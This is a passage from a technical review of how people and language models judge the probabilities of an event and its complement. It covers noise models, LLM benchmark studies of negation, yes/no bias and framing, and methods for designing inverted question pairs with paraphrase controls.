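Participants first answered the six questions about single results, in random order, so they judged "Biden wins Ohio" and "Trump wins Ohio" within moments of each other. Even so, their answers often did not sum to one. Across all complementary judgments in the study, 72.1% of the sums were above one.

Another candidate could in theory have won a state, so the two statements aren't exact opposites, but this can't explain the result because it would make the correct sum slightly less than one. The slider started at 50%, which might have pulled answers toward the middle, but an equal pull on both answers would leave their sum unchanged. Huang and colleagues suggest that naming each candidate had an unpacking effect. In support theory, "Biden wins" and "Trump wins" might each have a support of 10, while the vaguer "Biden doesn't win" and "Trump doesn't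 win" each have 7. Each candidate then gets a probability of 10/17, or about 0.59, and the sum is about 1.18.

An earlier experiment by Gunnar Epping and Jerome Busemeyer supports the same conclusion. When they described two options as "gift card A" and "gift card B" instead of "gift card A" and "not gift card A", people's probabilities for the two did not always add up to 1. The sum thus seems to depend on whether the second question negates the first or names a rival outcome. An evaluator who writes pairs for a language model has to choose between these two wordings.

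### Noise that leaves the sum at one

Two other theories start from the assumption that people have coherent probabilities but report them imperfectly. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts published the *probability-plus-noise model* in 2014. In this model, a person who wonders whether they'll enjoy a camping trip recalls earlier trips, or imagines some, and counts the share that were enjoyable. The person misreads each case with probability d, so that a good trip counts as a bad one or the reverse. If p is the underlying probability, a case counts as enjoyable either because it was and the person read it correctly, or because it wasn't and the person misread it. The average answer is therefore

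p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

The *Bayesian sampler*, which Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed in 2020, has no misreading. The person recalls N cases, of which S fit the event, but doesn't fully trust such a small sample and combines it with a prior expectation that favours neither side. The effect is the same as adding β imaginary cases for the event and β against it:

answer = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

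S is Np on average, so the average answer is

N/(N + 2β) × p + β/(N + 2β)

This is the same formula as in the other model, with d = β/(N + 2β). For example, a person who recalls eight cases and adds one imaginary case on each side gives the same average answers as someone who misreads a tenth of all cases. In both models, every answer moves towards one half.

For the complement, 1 − p takes the place of p. Adding the two average answers gives

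(1 − 2d)p + d + (1 − 2d)(1 − p) + d = (1 − 2d) + 2d = 1

The pull therefore has no effect on the average sum, however strong it is.

| Underlying probability | Average answer for the event (d = 0.1) | Average answer for the complement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 0.108 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.180 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.660 | 0.340 | 1 |

A forecaster with this distortion is underconfident, giving a probability of 0.82 to events that should get 0.90 based on its evidence. Even so, the mean signed deviation of its sums from one is zero. The mean absolute deviation is above zero if the forecaster draws a new sample for each question. For example, if each sample has eight cases, the forecaster adds one imaginary case to each side, and the underlying probability is one half, the mean absolute deviation is about 0.16. If the forecaster used the same eight cases for both questions, every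 sum would be exactly one.

Asking about more than two possible outcomes would reveal the pull. If exactly one of n outcomes must happen, the average answers sum to 1 + (n − 2)d. When d is 0.1, the sum is 1.1 for three outcomes and 1.4 for six. Both noise models therefore predict the same pattern as support theory, without assuming anything about how people describe the alternatives.

The result for pairs also depends on both questions being equally noisy. A question with "not" in it may be harder to process. If its error rate is 0.15 and that of the positive question is 0.10, the average sum differs from 1 by 0.05 × (2p − 1), where p is the event's underlying probability. The average sum is then 1.04 when p is 0.9 and 0.96 when p is 0.1. In a set with equally many likely and unlikely events, these deviations cancel, so an evaluator would see them only by examining the two groups separately.

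Costello and Watts similarly assume a higher error rate for conjunctions to explain the *conjunction fallacy*. In the best-known example, by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read a description of a woman named Linda that fits the stereotype of a feminist. Many then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist and a bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.12 for "bank teller" and 0.10 for "feminist and bank teller", and the error rates are 0.10 for the simple statement and 0.15 for the conjunction. The average answers are then 0.196 for the simple statement and 0.22 for the conjunction, so the less probable statement gets the higher answer. The answers for each statement and its negation still sum to one on average, provided both have the same error rate.

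Neither noise model fits what Huang and colleagues found, because random errors around an average of one would produce about as many sums below one as above it. Their participants must also have leaned toward yes.

### Tests that detect the pull

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied this research to four models, now mainly of historical interest: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and the 70-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. They used 24 pairs of events. Twelve concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and twelve concerned political and social developments by 2025, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union. For each pair, they asked for the probability of each event, of both, of at least one, and of each without the other. They put each question in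 a separate prompt and required the model to reply with a single number between 0 and 1.

They then combined the answers into eight expressions that equal zero if the probabilities are coherent. If noise pulls every answer towards one half by the same rule, each term with a plus sign adds a fixed amount, d, to the average result, and each term with a minus sign subtracts d. The underlying probabilities cancel, so the average result depends only on d and on how many more plus terms than minus terms the expression has.

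| Example | Surplus of plus terms | Average result | Result if every answer is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B, not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | d | 0.5 |
| P(A, not B) + P(B, not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 2d | 1 |

People's answers follow this pattern, and all four models' answers did too. Deviations from zero grew with the surplus of plus terms and were smaller in the larger model of each family, but no model was fully coherent. The last column of the table gives the limits that Zhu and Griffiths derive for a respondent who draws no samples and relies entirely on the prior.

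Zhu and Griffiths did not ask for the probability that a single event would not happen, so their study contains no inverted pairs. An inverted pair hides the pull because the evaluator assumes the total is 1 instead of asking for it. If the same noise affected an answer about "A or not A", the average answer would be 1 − d. The average answers for A and for not A would then add up to d more than that, as in the second row of the table.

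Zhu and Griffiths also submitted each prompt five times. The answers varied most when their average was near one half, as people's answers do and as the Bayesian sampler predicts. Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that training a model to predict the next word makes it behave like the sampler, because to predict well, the model must use prior expectations and the text so far to infer what process produced the text. Their derivation assumes that the order of items in a sequence doesn't matter, which they concede may not be true of the tokens in a prompt, and it replaces the most probable answer with the average one. The probability-plus-noise model fits their data as well as the Bayesian sampler does.

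### Claims and their negations under four methods

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested complements directly. They had GPT-4o write claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Removing duplicates and unsuitable claims left 517. GPT-4o also wrote a negation, a more specific version and a more general version of each claim, which Freedman and Toni checked by hand. They used 117 claims to choose a prompt and the other 400 for the test, though they tested GPT-4o on only 100 because of the cost.

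Each prompt contained one claim, so no model saw a claim's negation alongside it. Freedman and Toni compared four methods of obtaining the probability:

- **Direct:** the model writes a percentage. The result is the average of five replies.
- **Step by step:** the same prompt ends with an instruction to think step by step. The result is again the average of five replies.
- **Argumentative:** the model writes arguments for and against the claim, then arguments for and against those arguments, and rates the strength of each. A formula combines the ratings. Each claim gets one run.
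- **Token-weighted:** the result is the average of the five most probable numbers the model could write next, weighted by their probabilities. The smaller models didn't reliably answer with a bare number, so Freedman and Toni used this method only with the two OpenAI models.

The table shows the percentage of pairs whose sum missed 100% by more than ten points.

| Model | Direct | Step by step | Argumentative | Token-weighted |
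|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 94.2 | 93.2 | 72.0 | |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 76.5 | 82.2 | 73.5 | |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | 77.5 | 78.8 | 77.5 | |
| Gemma (7B) | 66.2 | 62.3 | 84.2 | |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 83.2 | 84.5 | 72.0 | |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 52.9 | 57.2 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 58.0 |

The prompting method made almost no difference on average. Across the seven models, about 72% of pairs failed with direct prompting, 73% with step-by-step prompting and 71% with the argumentative method. But the argumentative method reduced Llama 3's failure rate by 22 percentage points and increased Gemma's by 18. GPT-4o was tested on only 100 pairs, so its difference from GPT-4o mini could easily be due to chance.

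Token weighting also made little difference. This is not very surprising, because it averages over the percentages the model might have written, which makes it a smoother version of the written answer. Unlike the first-token readout, it doesn't use the weights on "yes" and "no".

Random variation is an unlikely explanation for most of these failures. Averaging five replies removes more than half of the noise, so single replies would need a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points for noise alone to make 52.9% of GPT-4o mini's pairs fail. Caution probably doesn't explain the failures either. The prompt encouraged moderate probabilities when the model was unsure, but pulling both answers equally towards 50% would leave their sum at 100%. It is unclear whether the models leaned towards "yes" or "no", because Freedman and Toni's tables give only the size of the deviations. Some negations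 may also have been ambiguous. For example, "left-handed people do not have a slightly higher average IQ" could be true because the difference is large.

Freedman and Toni also checked whether a model gave the more specific version of a claim a lower probability than the original. With direct prompting, GPT-4o did so for 66% of claims and Gemma for only 45%. Equal probabilities counted as errors, which heavily penalizes models that tend to write round numbers. Gemma had the lowest failure rate of the five smaller models on pairs but the worst result of all seven models on specific claims. Llama 3 failed on 94% of pairs but correctly gave 60% of the specific claims a lower probability. One possible reason is that Gemma gave many claims similar, middling probabilities, which would help it on pairs but produce ties on specific claims.

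### GPT-5 on the election questions

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave Huang and colleagues' questionnaire to the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025. They ran one 78-question session for each of the 553 participants in two of the original groups. In each session, they first assigned GPT-5 the participant's age, sex, education and home state. They then gave it the original instructions, including a request to answer intuitively and as if the result of the 2020 election were still unknown.

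| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute deviation for "Trump wins" and "Biden wins" | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Mean absolute deviation for the four combined results in two states | 1.250 | 0.00108 |
| Conjunctions more probable than at least one component | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Disjunctions less probable than at least one component | 57.5% | 18.7% |

GPT-5's result on pairs is close to perfect. Its mean of 0.00004 is equivalent to about seven errors of one percentage point in 1,659 pairs. But nearly one in five of its judgments of conjunctions and disjunctions broke a rule of probability. Almost all of these (99.5% of each kind) were *single* errors, in which GPT-5 rated a conjunction as more probable than only one of its components, or a disjunction as less probable than only one. Many may have been small, because a difference of one percentage point was enough to count.

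*Double* errors, in which a conjunction is rated more probable than both of its components, were common in people, but the two papers report different rates. Imannezhad and colleagues classify 37.0% of the human conjunction errors as double. Huang and colleagues classify 62% as double and 38% as single for the full sample. Huang and colleagues found no noticeable differences between the groups, so one of the papers probably has the labels "single" and "double" swapped.

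A model that answered 50 to everything would also have perfect pair sums and make no conjunction or disjunction errors. To rule this out, Imannezhad and colleagues compared GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates in each state. On average, Trump's probability was higher than Biden's by 84 points in Montana, 82 in Missouri, 36 in Ohio and 10 in Georgia, while Biden's was higher by 39 points in Michigan and 33 in Nevada. GPT-5 was clearly not giving noncommittal answers, and it was not simply repeating the election results either, since it favored Trump in Georgia, which Biden won.

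Imannezhad and colleagues also ran 100 sessions about the 2028 election, using "the Democratic candidate" and "the Republican candidate" instead of names. The pair sums were no worse, and the error rates fell to 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions. Knowledge of the outcome therefore doesn't explain GPT-5's advantage over people.

The study's design may also explain the near-perfect pairs. To imitate human memory, each prompt included the seven most recent questions with GPT-5's answers. The six questions about single results came first, so GPT-5 could always see its answer to the first half of a pair when it judged the second, and it only had to subtract that number from 100. GPT-5's 0.00004 shows that it can match an answer it has just given, but not that it would give matching answers in separate sessions.

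The same feature may explain why GPT-5 did worse on conjunctions. The GPT-5 sessions copied the block structure of the human questionnaire, which asked four conditional questions about a pair of states before the four conjunctions. Most of the answers about single states had therefore dropped out of the prompt by the time GPT-5 judged the conjunctions. The four conjunctions were close together, and their probabilities, which must sum to one, again did so almost perfectly. GPT-5 was thus most coherent when the related answers were still in the prompt. Imannezhad and colleagues expected the number of visible answers to have only a minor influence, but they didn't vary it, so the explanation remains untested.

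They draw a different conclusion from the errors, which they take as a sign of a single underlying mechanism. Across sessions, GPT-5's conjunction and disjunction errors had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people. They compare this mechanism to an early model of human judgment that borrows its mathematics from quantum theory and permits single errors but not double ones. They also caution that the correlation could arise because the errors were so small. The questionnaire could also be the cause, because the two sets of states had very different error rates, and pooling them would produce a correlation even if the errors were unrelated within each set. The participants' assigned characteristics had little effect, so the 553 sessions are closer to many repetitions of two questionnaires than to 553 independent tests.

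GPT-5's pair sums can be good even though its conjunctions are faulty, because complementarity relates each statement only to its own negation. It does not require "Trump wins Georgia and Montana" to be no more probable than "Trump wins Georgia". Suppose a model gives the conjunction 0.58 and its negation 0.42, and gives "Trump wins Georgia" 0.55 and its negation 0.45. Both pairs sum to exactly one. But someone who used these probabilities as prices, buying a ticket on the conjunction for 0.58 and selling one on Georgia for 0.55, would lose at least 0.03 whatever happened, because they would have to pay out on Georgia every time the conjunction paid. An evaluator can find this Dutch book only by comparing the model's answers for the conjunction and its component.

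## Experiments on the wording of the two questions

The wording of a pair can make it fail the test in two ways. If the second question isn't the exact complement of the first, even a coherent forecaster's answers won't sum to one. This error can be found by logic alone. If the questions are exact complements, the answers should sum to one, but the way each question names its outcome can still shift them, and measuring that effect takes experiments.

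### Pairs that are not true complements

To check a pair, list every way the matter could turn out. In each case, exactly one of the two questions should have the answer "yes". The pair is faulty if some outcome makes both answers "yes" or makes both "no". For a coherent forecaster,

sum = 1 + P(both answers are "yes") − P(both answers are "no")

A model appears to favor "yes" when both questions can have the answer yes, and to favor "no" when both can have the answer no. The same check applies whether a person or a program wrote the pair.

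| Fault | First question | Faulty opposite | Corrected opposite | Coherent sum of the faulty pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing middle case | Will the central bank raise its interest rate in March? | Will the central bank lower its interest rate in March? | Will the central bank lower its interest rate or leave it unchanged in March? | Below 1 |
| Wrong scope | Will any of the three countries ratify the treaty this year? | Will any of the three countries not ratify the treaty this year? | Will none of the three countries ratify the treaty this year? | Above 1 |
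| Changed deadline | Will the bridge open by the end of June? | Will the bridge open after the end of June? | Will the bridge not open by the end of June? | Below 1 |
| Changed resolution rule | Will the first official estimate put unemployment above 5%? | Will the final official estimate put unemployment at 5% or lower? | Will the first official estimate put unemployment at 5% or lower? | Above or below 1 |
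| Dropped condition | If parliament votes on the bill, will it pass? | Will the bill not pass? | If parliament votes on the bill, will it not pass? | Above 1 |

These faults can move the sum of the answers far from 1. A forecaster who gives 0.3 to a rate rise, 0.1 to a cut and 0.6 to no change is coherent, but their answers to "Will rates rise?" and "Will rates be cut?" sum to 0.4. Numerical limits cause a smaller version of the problem. "Above 5%" and "below 5%" leave out exactly 5%, while "at least 5%" and "at most 5%" both include it.

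If each of the three countries independently has an even chance of ratifying, the probability that at least one ratifies is 0.875, and so is the probability that at least one does not, so the two sum to 1.75. Asking whether all will ratify and whether none will is no better, because those probabilities sum to 0.25. The complement of "all will ratify" is "at least one will not". The question "Will all three countries not ratify?" is best avoided because it can mean either that none will or that not all will.

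The faulty deadline question leaves out the possibility that the bridge never opens. Shifting the deadline can also make the two questions overlap. If the second question asks whether the bridge will not have opened by the end of May, an opening in June makes both answers "yes". With the unemployment estimates, the error depends on whether a revision is more likely to move the figure from above 5% to below it or from below to above.

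Both questions in a conditional pair need the same condition. Suppose parliament has a 0.5 chance of voting on a bill, and the bill has a 0.6 chance of passing if parliament votes. If only the first question includes the condition, the coherent answers are 0.6 and 0.7, because the second question also covers the case where no vote takes place. If both include it, the coherent answers are 0.6 and 0.4. But if parliament never votes, both conditional questions are void, and a model might count a void question as "no" and answer 0.3 and 0.2. The prompt can prevent this by saying "Assume that parliament votes on the bill." The evaluator can then check that the answers sum to 1 even if the vote never happens.

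### True complements with unequal wording

A true complement can still differ from the first question in difficulty or tone. The most serious risk is that the model overlooks the word "not". Let P be its probability for the event and k the share of cases in which it answers the positive question instead of the negative one. Its average answer to the negative question is then (1 − k)(1 − P) + kP, and the average sum is

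1 + k(2P − 1)

A model that always overlooks the word "not" gives the same probability for both questions. Its two answers sum to 1.8 for an event with a probability of 0.9 and to 0.2 for an event with a probability of 0.1. In a set with equal numbers of likely and unlikely events, the signed deviations from 1 average zero, even though the answers in nearly every pair fail to sum to 1.

Other differences in wording could have different effects.

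| Difference | Example of the second question | Possible error | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "not" | "Will the bill not pass?" | The model overlooks "not" | Above 1 for likely events, below 1 for unlikely ones |
| Antonym | "Will the patient die this year?" after "Will the patient survive this year?" | Each word brings to mind reasons for the outcome it names | Above 1 |
| Double negative | "Is the claim not unsupported?" after "Is the claim unsupported?" | The model drops one of the negatives | The same as for "not" |
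| Leading negative question | "Won't the bill pass?" | The model treats it as "The bill will pass, won't it?" | The same as for "not", and higher if the model also tends to agree |
| Good and bad outcomes | "Will the treatment do no good?" after "Will the treatment do any good?" | Optimism raises one answer and lowers the other | None if the two shifts are equal |
| "Fail to" | "Will the firm fail to deliver?" | The model excludes cases in which the firm never tries | Below 1 |

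Several of these errors could occur together. For example, naming a bad outcome might raise the probability that an otherwise optimistic model gives it.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) make the most detailed comparison of negated questions in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They gave 29 models short premises containing words such as "probably", "might" and "must", and asked whether a conclusion followed. In one example, the premise is that a man called Savir must be at a party, and the question is whether he will probably be there. The correct answer is "yes" when the question begins "Is it true that…?" and "no" in the negated version, which begins "Is it false that…?"

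The benchmark has 14,320 prompts based on 13 patterns of inference, ten valid and three invalid. Hasan and colleagues wrote each question in five forms, each with a negated counterpart. The table shows average accuracy across the models.

| Affirmative question | Accuracy | Negated question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that…? | 71.0% | Is it false that…? | 58.4% |
| Is it correct that…? | 69.9% | Is it incorrect that…? | 56.0% |
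| Is it probable that…? | 71.4% | Is it not probable that…? | 56.5% |
| Is it valid to conclude that…? | 67.6% | Is it invalid to conclude that…? | 48.8% |
| Does it follow that…? | 67.7% | Does it not follow that…? | 29.2% |

The affirmative forms differ in accuracy by less than four percentage points. Negation lowers accuracy by 12 to 38 points, so it has a far larger effect than an ordinary change of wording, at least on average.

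Hasan and colleagues then compared two ways to negate the same question. Accuracy was 52.3% with a negative adjective ("Is it incorrect that…?", "Is it invalid to conclude that…?") and 33.6% with "not" ("Is it not correct that…?", "Is it not valid to conclude that…?"). Of the 29 models, 25 did better with the adjective. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% with the adjective to 17.5% with "not", and its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

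Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on the ambiguous form in more than four cases out of five. Hasan and colleagues suggest that this form confuses the models, but a confused model would be right about half the time. Sonnet 4.6 probably treated "Is it not correct that…?" as a request for agreement, where "yes" means that the statement is correct. Many English speakers would do the same, so some of these "errors" may be a different reading of the question. That doesn't explain every result, since "Is it not probable that…?" can be read in a similar way but did about as well as "Is it incorrect that…?"

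Either explanation is a reason to avoid "Is it not…?" in an inverted pair. A model gives nearly the same probability for both questions whether it treats this wording as a request for agreement or ignores "not".

One of the 13 patterns expresses complementarity in words: if something is probable, it is not probable that it won't happen. Models answered these questions correctly 57.8% of the time. They may have struggled more with the stacked negatives than with probability, because the affirmative version already contains two negatives and the negated version adds "false" or another negative. Hasan and colleagues also cite an audit by Katherine Elkins and Jon Chun, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation.

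All these results concern yes/no answers, not probabilities. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so models that reason before answering might do better.

### Overlooked negation

Language models had trouble with negation before today's chatbots. In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found that the models of the time completed "Birds can…" and "Birds cannot…" in much the same way. Hasan and colleagues summarize two larger studies from 2023. In one, Truong and others tested GPT-3 and related models on six sets of negation questions and found that the models often missed the negation. Larger models were no better, and sometimes worse, unless developers had trained them to follow instructions. In the other, García-Ferrero and others used about 400,000 sentences and concluded that models relied on superficial cues. Training on the task helped but did not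 fully solve the problem.

Newer models still make this mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" They then asked the negated version, "What is not the capital of Spain?", without showing the model the first exchange. Any other city would have been a suitable answer, but the eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases on average. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%.

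People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat the "not" as a typing error. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but this doesn't rule out that explanation. Their analysis of the internal activity of four open models fits a different explanation. When these models handle "not" correctly, the components that retrieve "Madrid" become less active and others promote an alternative such as "Paris". When the models fail, the reduction is too small to outweigh the support for "Madrid".

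In the open models, repetition was also more common when the model was more confident of its original answer. If the same is true of probability questions, which Yoon and colleagues did not test, the worst pairs would be those about the most likely events. A model that overlooks "not" gives the same probability twice, so its two answers add up to 1.1 when P is 0.55 and 1.9 when P is 0.95.

### Leans towards "yes" and "no"

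Survey researchers call people's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content *acquiescence*. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for this tendency on nine classification tasks, using legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral wording offered two options, as in "What kind of clause is this? Just answer 'Valid' or 'Void'." The other wordings were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree…?" and "Do you disagree…?"

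In English, all five models answered "no" to "Is this clause valid?" more often than they chose the second option, "void", in the neutral question. The increase ranged from 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that models favour the word "no" in English, whether it expresses agreement or disagreement, and finds no clear pattern in German or Polish.

The "disagree" questions don't support this conclusion. Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option, but "no, I don't disagree that the clause is valid" corresponds to the first option. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 2,915 times out of 3,394 on the neutral question, so it should have answered "no" to the "disagree" question about 2,915 times, but it did so only 1,390 times.

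The "agree" and "disagree" questions are close to an inverted pair. Braun counted how often each model answered "yes" to them in English.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree…?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree…?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 0.75 | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.38 | 0.92 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.98 |

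Four of the five models clearly lean towards "yes" on this measure. The two questions aren't exact opposites, since someone with no opinion neither agrees nor disagrees, but this would lower the sum. In Polish, the sum is above one for all five models, and in German the results are mixed. The increase in "no" answers to "Is this clause valid?" may have another cause. The neutral question always listed "valid" first, and models often favour the first option.

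Other studies do find a lean toward "no". Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to four models in two formats. One required "yes" or "no", and the other offered a choice between two worded options. The models preferred the negative answer more strongly in the yes/no format, which suggests that they favor the word "no" more than the negative meaning. The preference was strongest when a model lacked the knowledge to answer. Giving the model relevant text or the option "I don't know" generally reduced the lean, while asking it to reason step by step tended to increase it. A model with this lean would answer "no" to both questions in an inverted pair about an unfamiliar subject, and its signed deviation would be negative.

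*RBCorr* (2026) also reports a moderate lean towards "no" in all the models it tested on yes/no questions. The lean was usually weaker in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. In Hasan and colleagues' benchmark, however, 15 of the 29 models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". The smallest Qwen3 model answered "yes" to almost everything, while seven of the nine best models leaned towards "no". An evaluator therefore has to measure the direction of the lean for each model and wording.

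A yes-lean can have several causes. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Haonan Huang tried to separate them in an experiment with more than 1.35 million calls to ten recent models. The models read moral dilemmas and answered whether they approved of a course of action or, in a separate call, whether they opposed it. The main measure, the signed deviation, is the sum of the shares of "yes" answers to the two questions, minus one.

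Half the prompts listed "yes" before "no", and half listed "no" first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the deviation was −0.91 with "yes" first, so the model nearly always answered "no" to both questions. With "no" first, it was −0.49. The average, −0.70, is the effect that doesn't depend on order, and the order moved the deviation 0.21 to either side of it. Some of the model's replies were unusable, so the exact values are uncertain. A model that neither approves nor opposes could also answer "no" twice without contradicting itself, although this wouldn't explain why the order mattered.

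Haonan Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and balanced their order. GPT-5.6 Luna, whose deviation was only −0.08 on the original questions, then favoured the option that affirmed the question by 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. A bias against the word "yes" may have hidden a tendency to accept whatever the question proposed. A small signed deviation may therefore come from two opposite biases that cancel each other.

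The deviations were largest on dilemmas where a model gave the two answers nearly equal probability, and almost disappeared where it gave one answer a much higher probability. A model with a strong lean can therefore look consistent on a set of easy questions.

### Good and bad outcomes

Psychologists have long known that people choose differently when a description emphasizes gains instead of losses. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for this effect with 240 decisions about health, money, education and careers, and legal matters. In one example, a user is considering investing $8,000 in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not.

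Each decision appeared with four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and in three versions (gain, loss and neutral), for 2,880 prompts in all. The models recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o mini. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63% of cases were reversals between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version. The models also rated the risk 0.285 points higher on average in the loss version.

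Zhang and colleagues checked whether random variation could explain this by having three of the models answer a smaller set of reworded prompts three times. Repeated answers to the same version disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed in 34.3%.

The study's prompts stated the probabilities, which were always complementary, whereas a test of inverted pairs asks the model to estimate them. The results therefore show that a model can give different advice when given equivalent probabilities, but not whether its own estimates would sum to one. The different advice may also be rational, because a user who mentions the 40% chance of failure may seem more worried than one who mentions the 60% chance of success, and a cautious adviser could take that into account.

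More information doesn't reliably remove the effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose a safe option more often when the prompt described it by lives saved rather than lives lost. Additional details reduced this gap in most models, but brought it within ten percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and amount of information. The study tested only models that answer without reasoning first. It cites work by Luise Ge and colleagues that found reasoning models largely insensitive to such framing. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason before answering, changed about a third of their recommendations.

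Effects can be much larger when two descriptions differ in emphasis as well as in the outcome they name. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a group decision, the first emphasizing individual risk and the second cooperation. The models chose the same option in 4.3% of trials with the first version and in 68.8% with the second.

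### A design with a paraphrase control

Changes unrelated to negation or emphasis can also affect an answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)". A pair's deviation therefore means little unless the evaluator knows how much ordinary rewording changes the answers. Zhang and colleagues' 7.1% doesn't measure this, because it comes from repeating identical prompts.

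An event with a numerical threshold is a useful starting point because its exact complement can be stated without the word "not". The evaluator can then write each side with and without "not". Suppose a model gives these invented answers in four separate sessions.

| Outcome | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout is 60% or higher | "Will turnout be 60% or higher?" 0.80 | "Will turnout not be below 60%?" 0.35 |
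| Turnout is below 60% | "Will turnout be below 60%?" 0.20 | "Will turnout not be 60% or higher?" 0.65 |

The model's probabilities of "yes" for the two questions without "not" sum to one, and so do those for the two questions with it. But its probabilities for "Will turnout be 60% or higher?" and "Will turnout not be 60% or higher?" sum to 1.45, because this model overlooks the word "not" three quarters of the time. An evaluator who used only this last pair might have concluded that the model leans towards "yes" or has incoherent beliefs about turnout.

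Each side should also have several neutral wordings, such as "Will turnout reach 60%?" and "Is it true that turnout will be at least 60%?" In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) also combine plain and negated questions with paraphrases, but some of their wordings end in "correct?" or "right?", which invites agreement. They report that nine open models could have high average accuracy but almost never answered every version of a question correctly. Requiring every answer to be correct is very strict, because most cases had at least 54 yes/no versions. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each version right, independently of the others, it would get all 54 right only about 6% of the time. Average differences between wordings are more informative.

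These averages can be compared directly with the deviation of an inverted pair, because both are based on differences between two estimates of the event's probability. A pair's answers s and n give the estimates s and 1 − n, and the signed deviation is the difference between them. The answers to two positive wordings are also two estimates of that probability. The *paraphrase baseline* is the average size of the difference between answers to different wordings within each side of the pair.

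Suppose an evaluator has three positive and three negative wordings for each of two events, and so nine possible pairs for each.

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the positive wordings | 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 | 0.52, 0.66, 0.80 |
| Answers to the negative wordings | 0.44, 0.47, 0.50 | 0.26, 0.38, 0.50 |
| Mean absolute deviation of the nine pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Paraphrase baseline | 0.05 | 0.17 |
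| Mean signed deviation | +0.13 | +0.04 |

The pairs of opposite questions have the same mean absolute deviation for both events. For event A, switching to the opposite question moves the estimate almost three times as far as rewording does, so the model responds to the inversion itself. For event B, rewording moves the estimate further than switching does, so the deviation gives no evidence of a problem specific to opposite questions. Random variation affects both measures equally if the evaluator collects the same number of replies for every wording.

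Two events are too few for a conclusion. With many events, the evaluator can convert every negative answer n to 1 − n, shuffle the labels "positive" and "negative" among the answers for each event, and recalculate the gap between deviation and baseline. If few shuffles produce a gap as large as the one with the original labels, chance differences between wordings are an unlikely explanation. As with the noise floor, the mean signed deviation is a better measure of the lean's size than what remains after subtracting the baseline. New events add more evidence than new wordings of old ones. Haonan Huang's intervals, for instance, are based on at most 18 dilemmas, despite the roughly one million calls.

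The set should contain about as many events that happen as don't, and about as many likely events as unlikely ones. Otherwise, a model that sometimes overlooks the word "not" can seem to favour "yes". Suppose 80 of 100 events have a probability of 0.9 and the other 20 have a probability of 0.1. A model that overlooks "not" a quarter of the time would have a mean signed deviation of +0.12 without favouring "yes". With 50 events of each kind, the mean would be zero.

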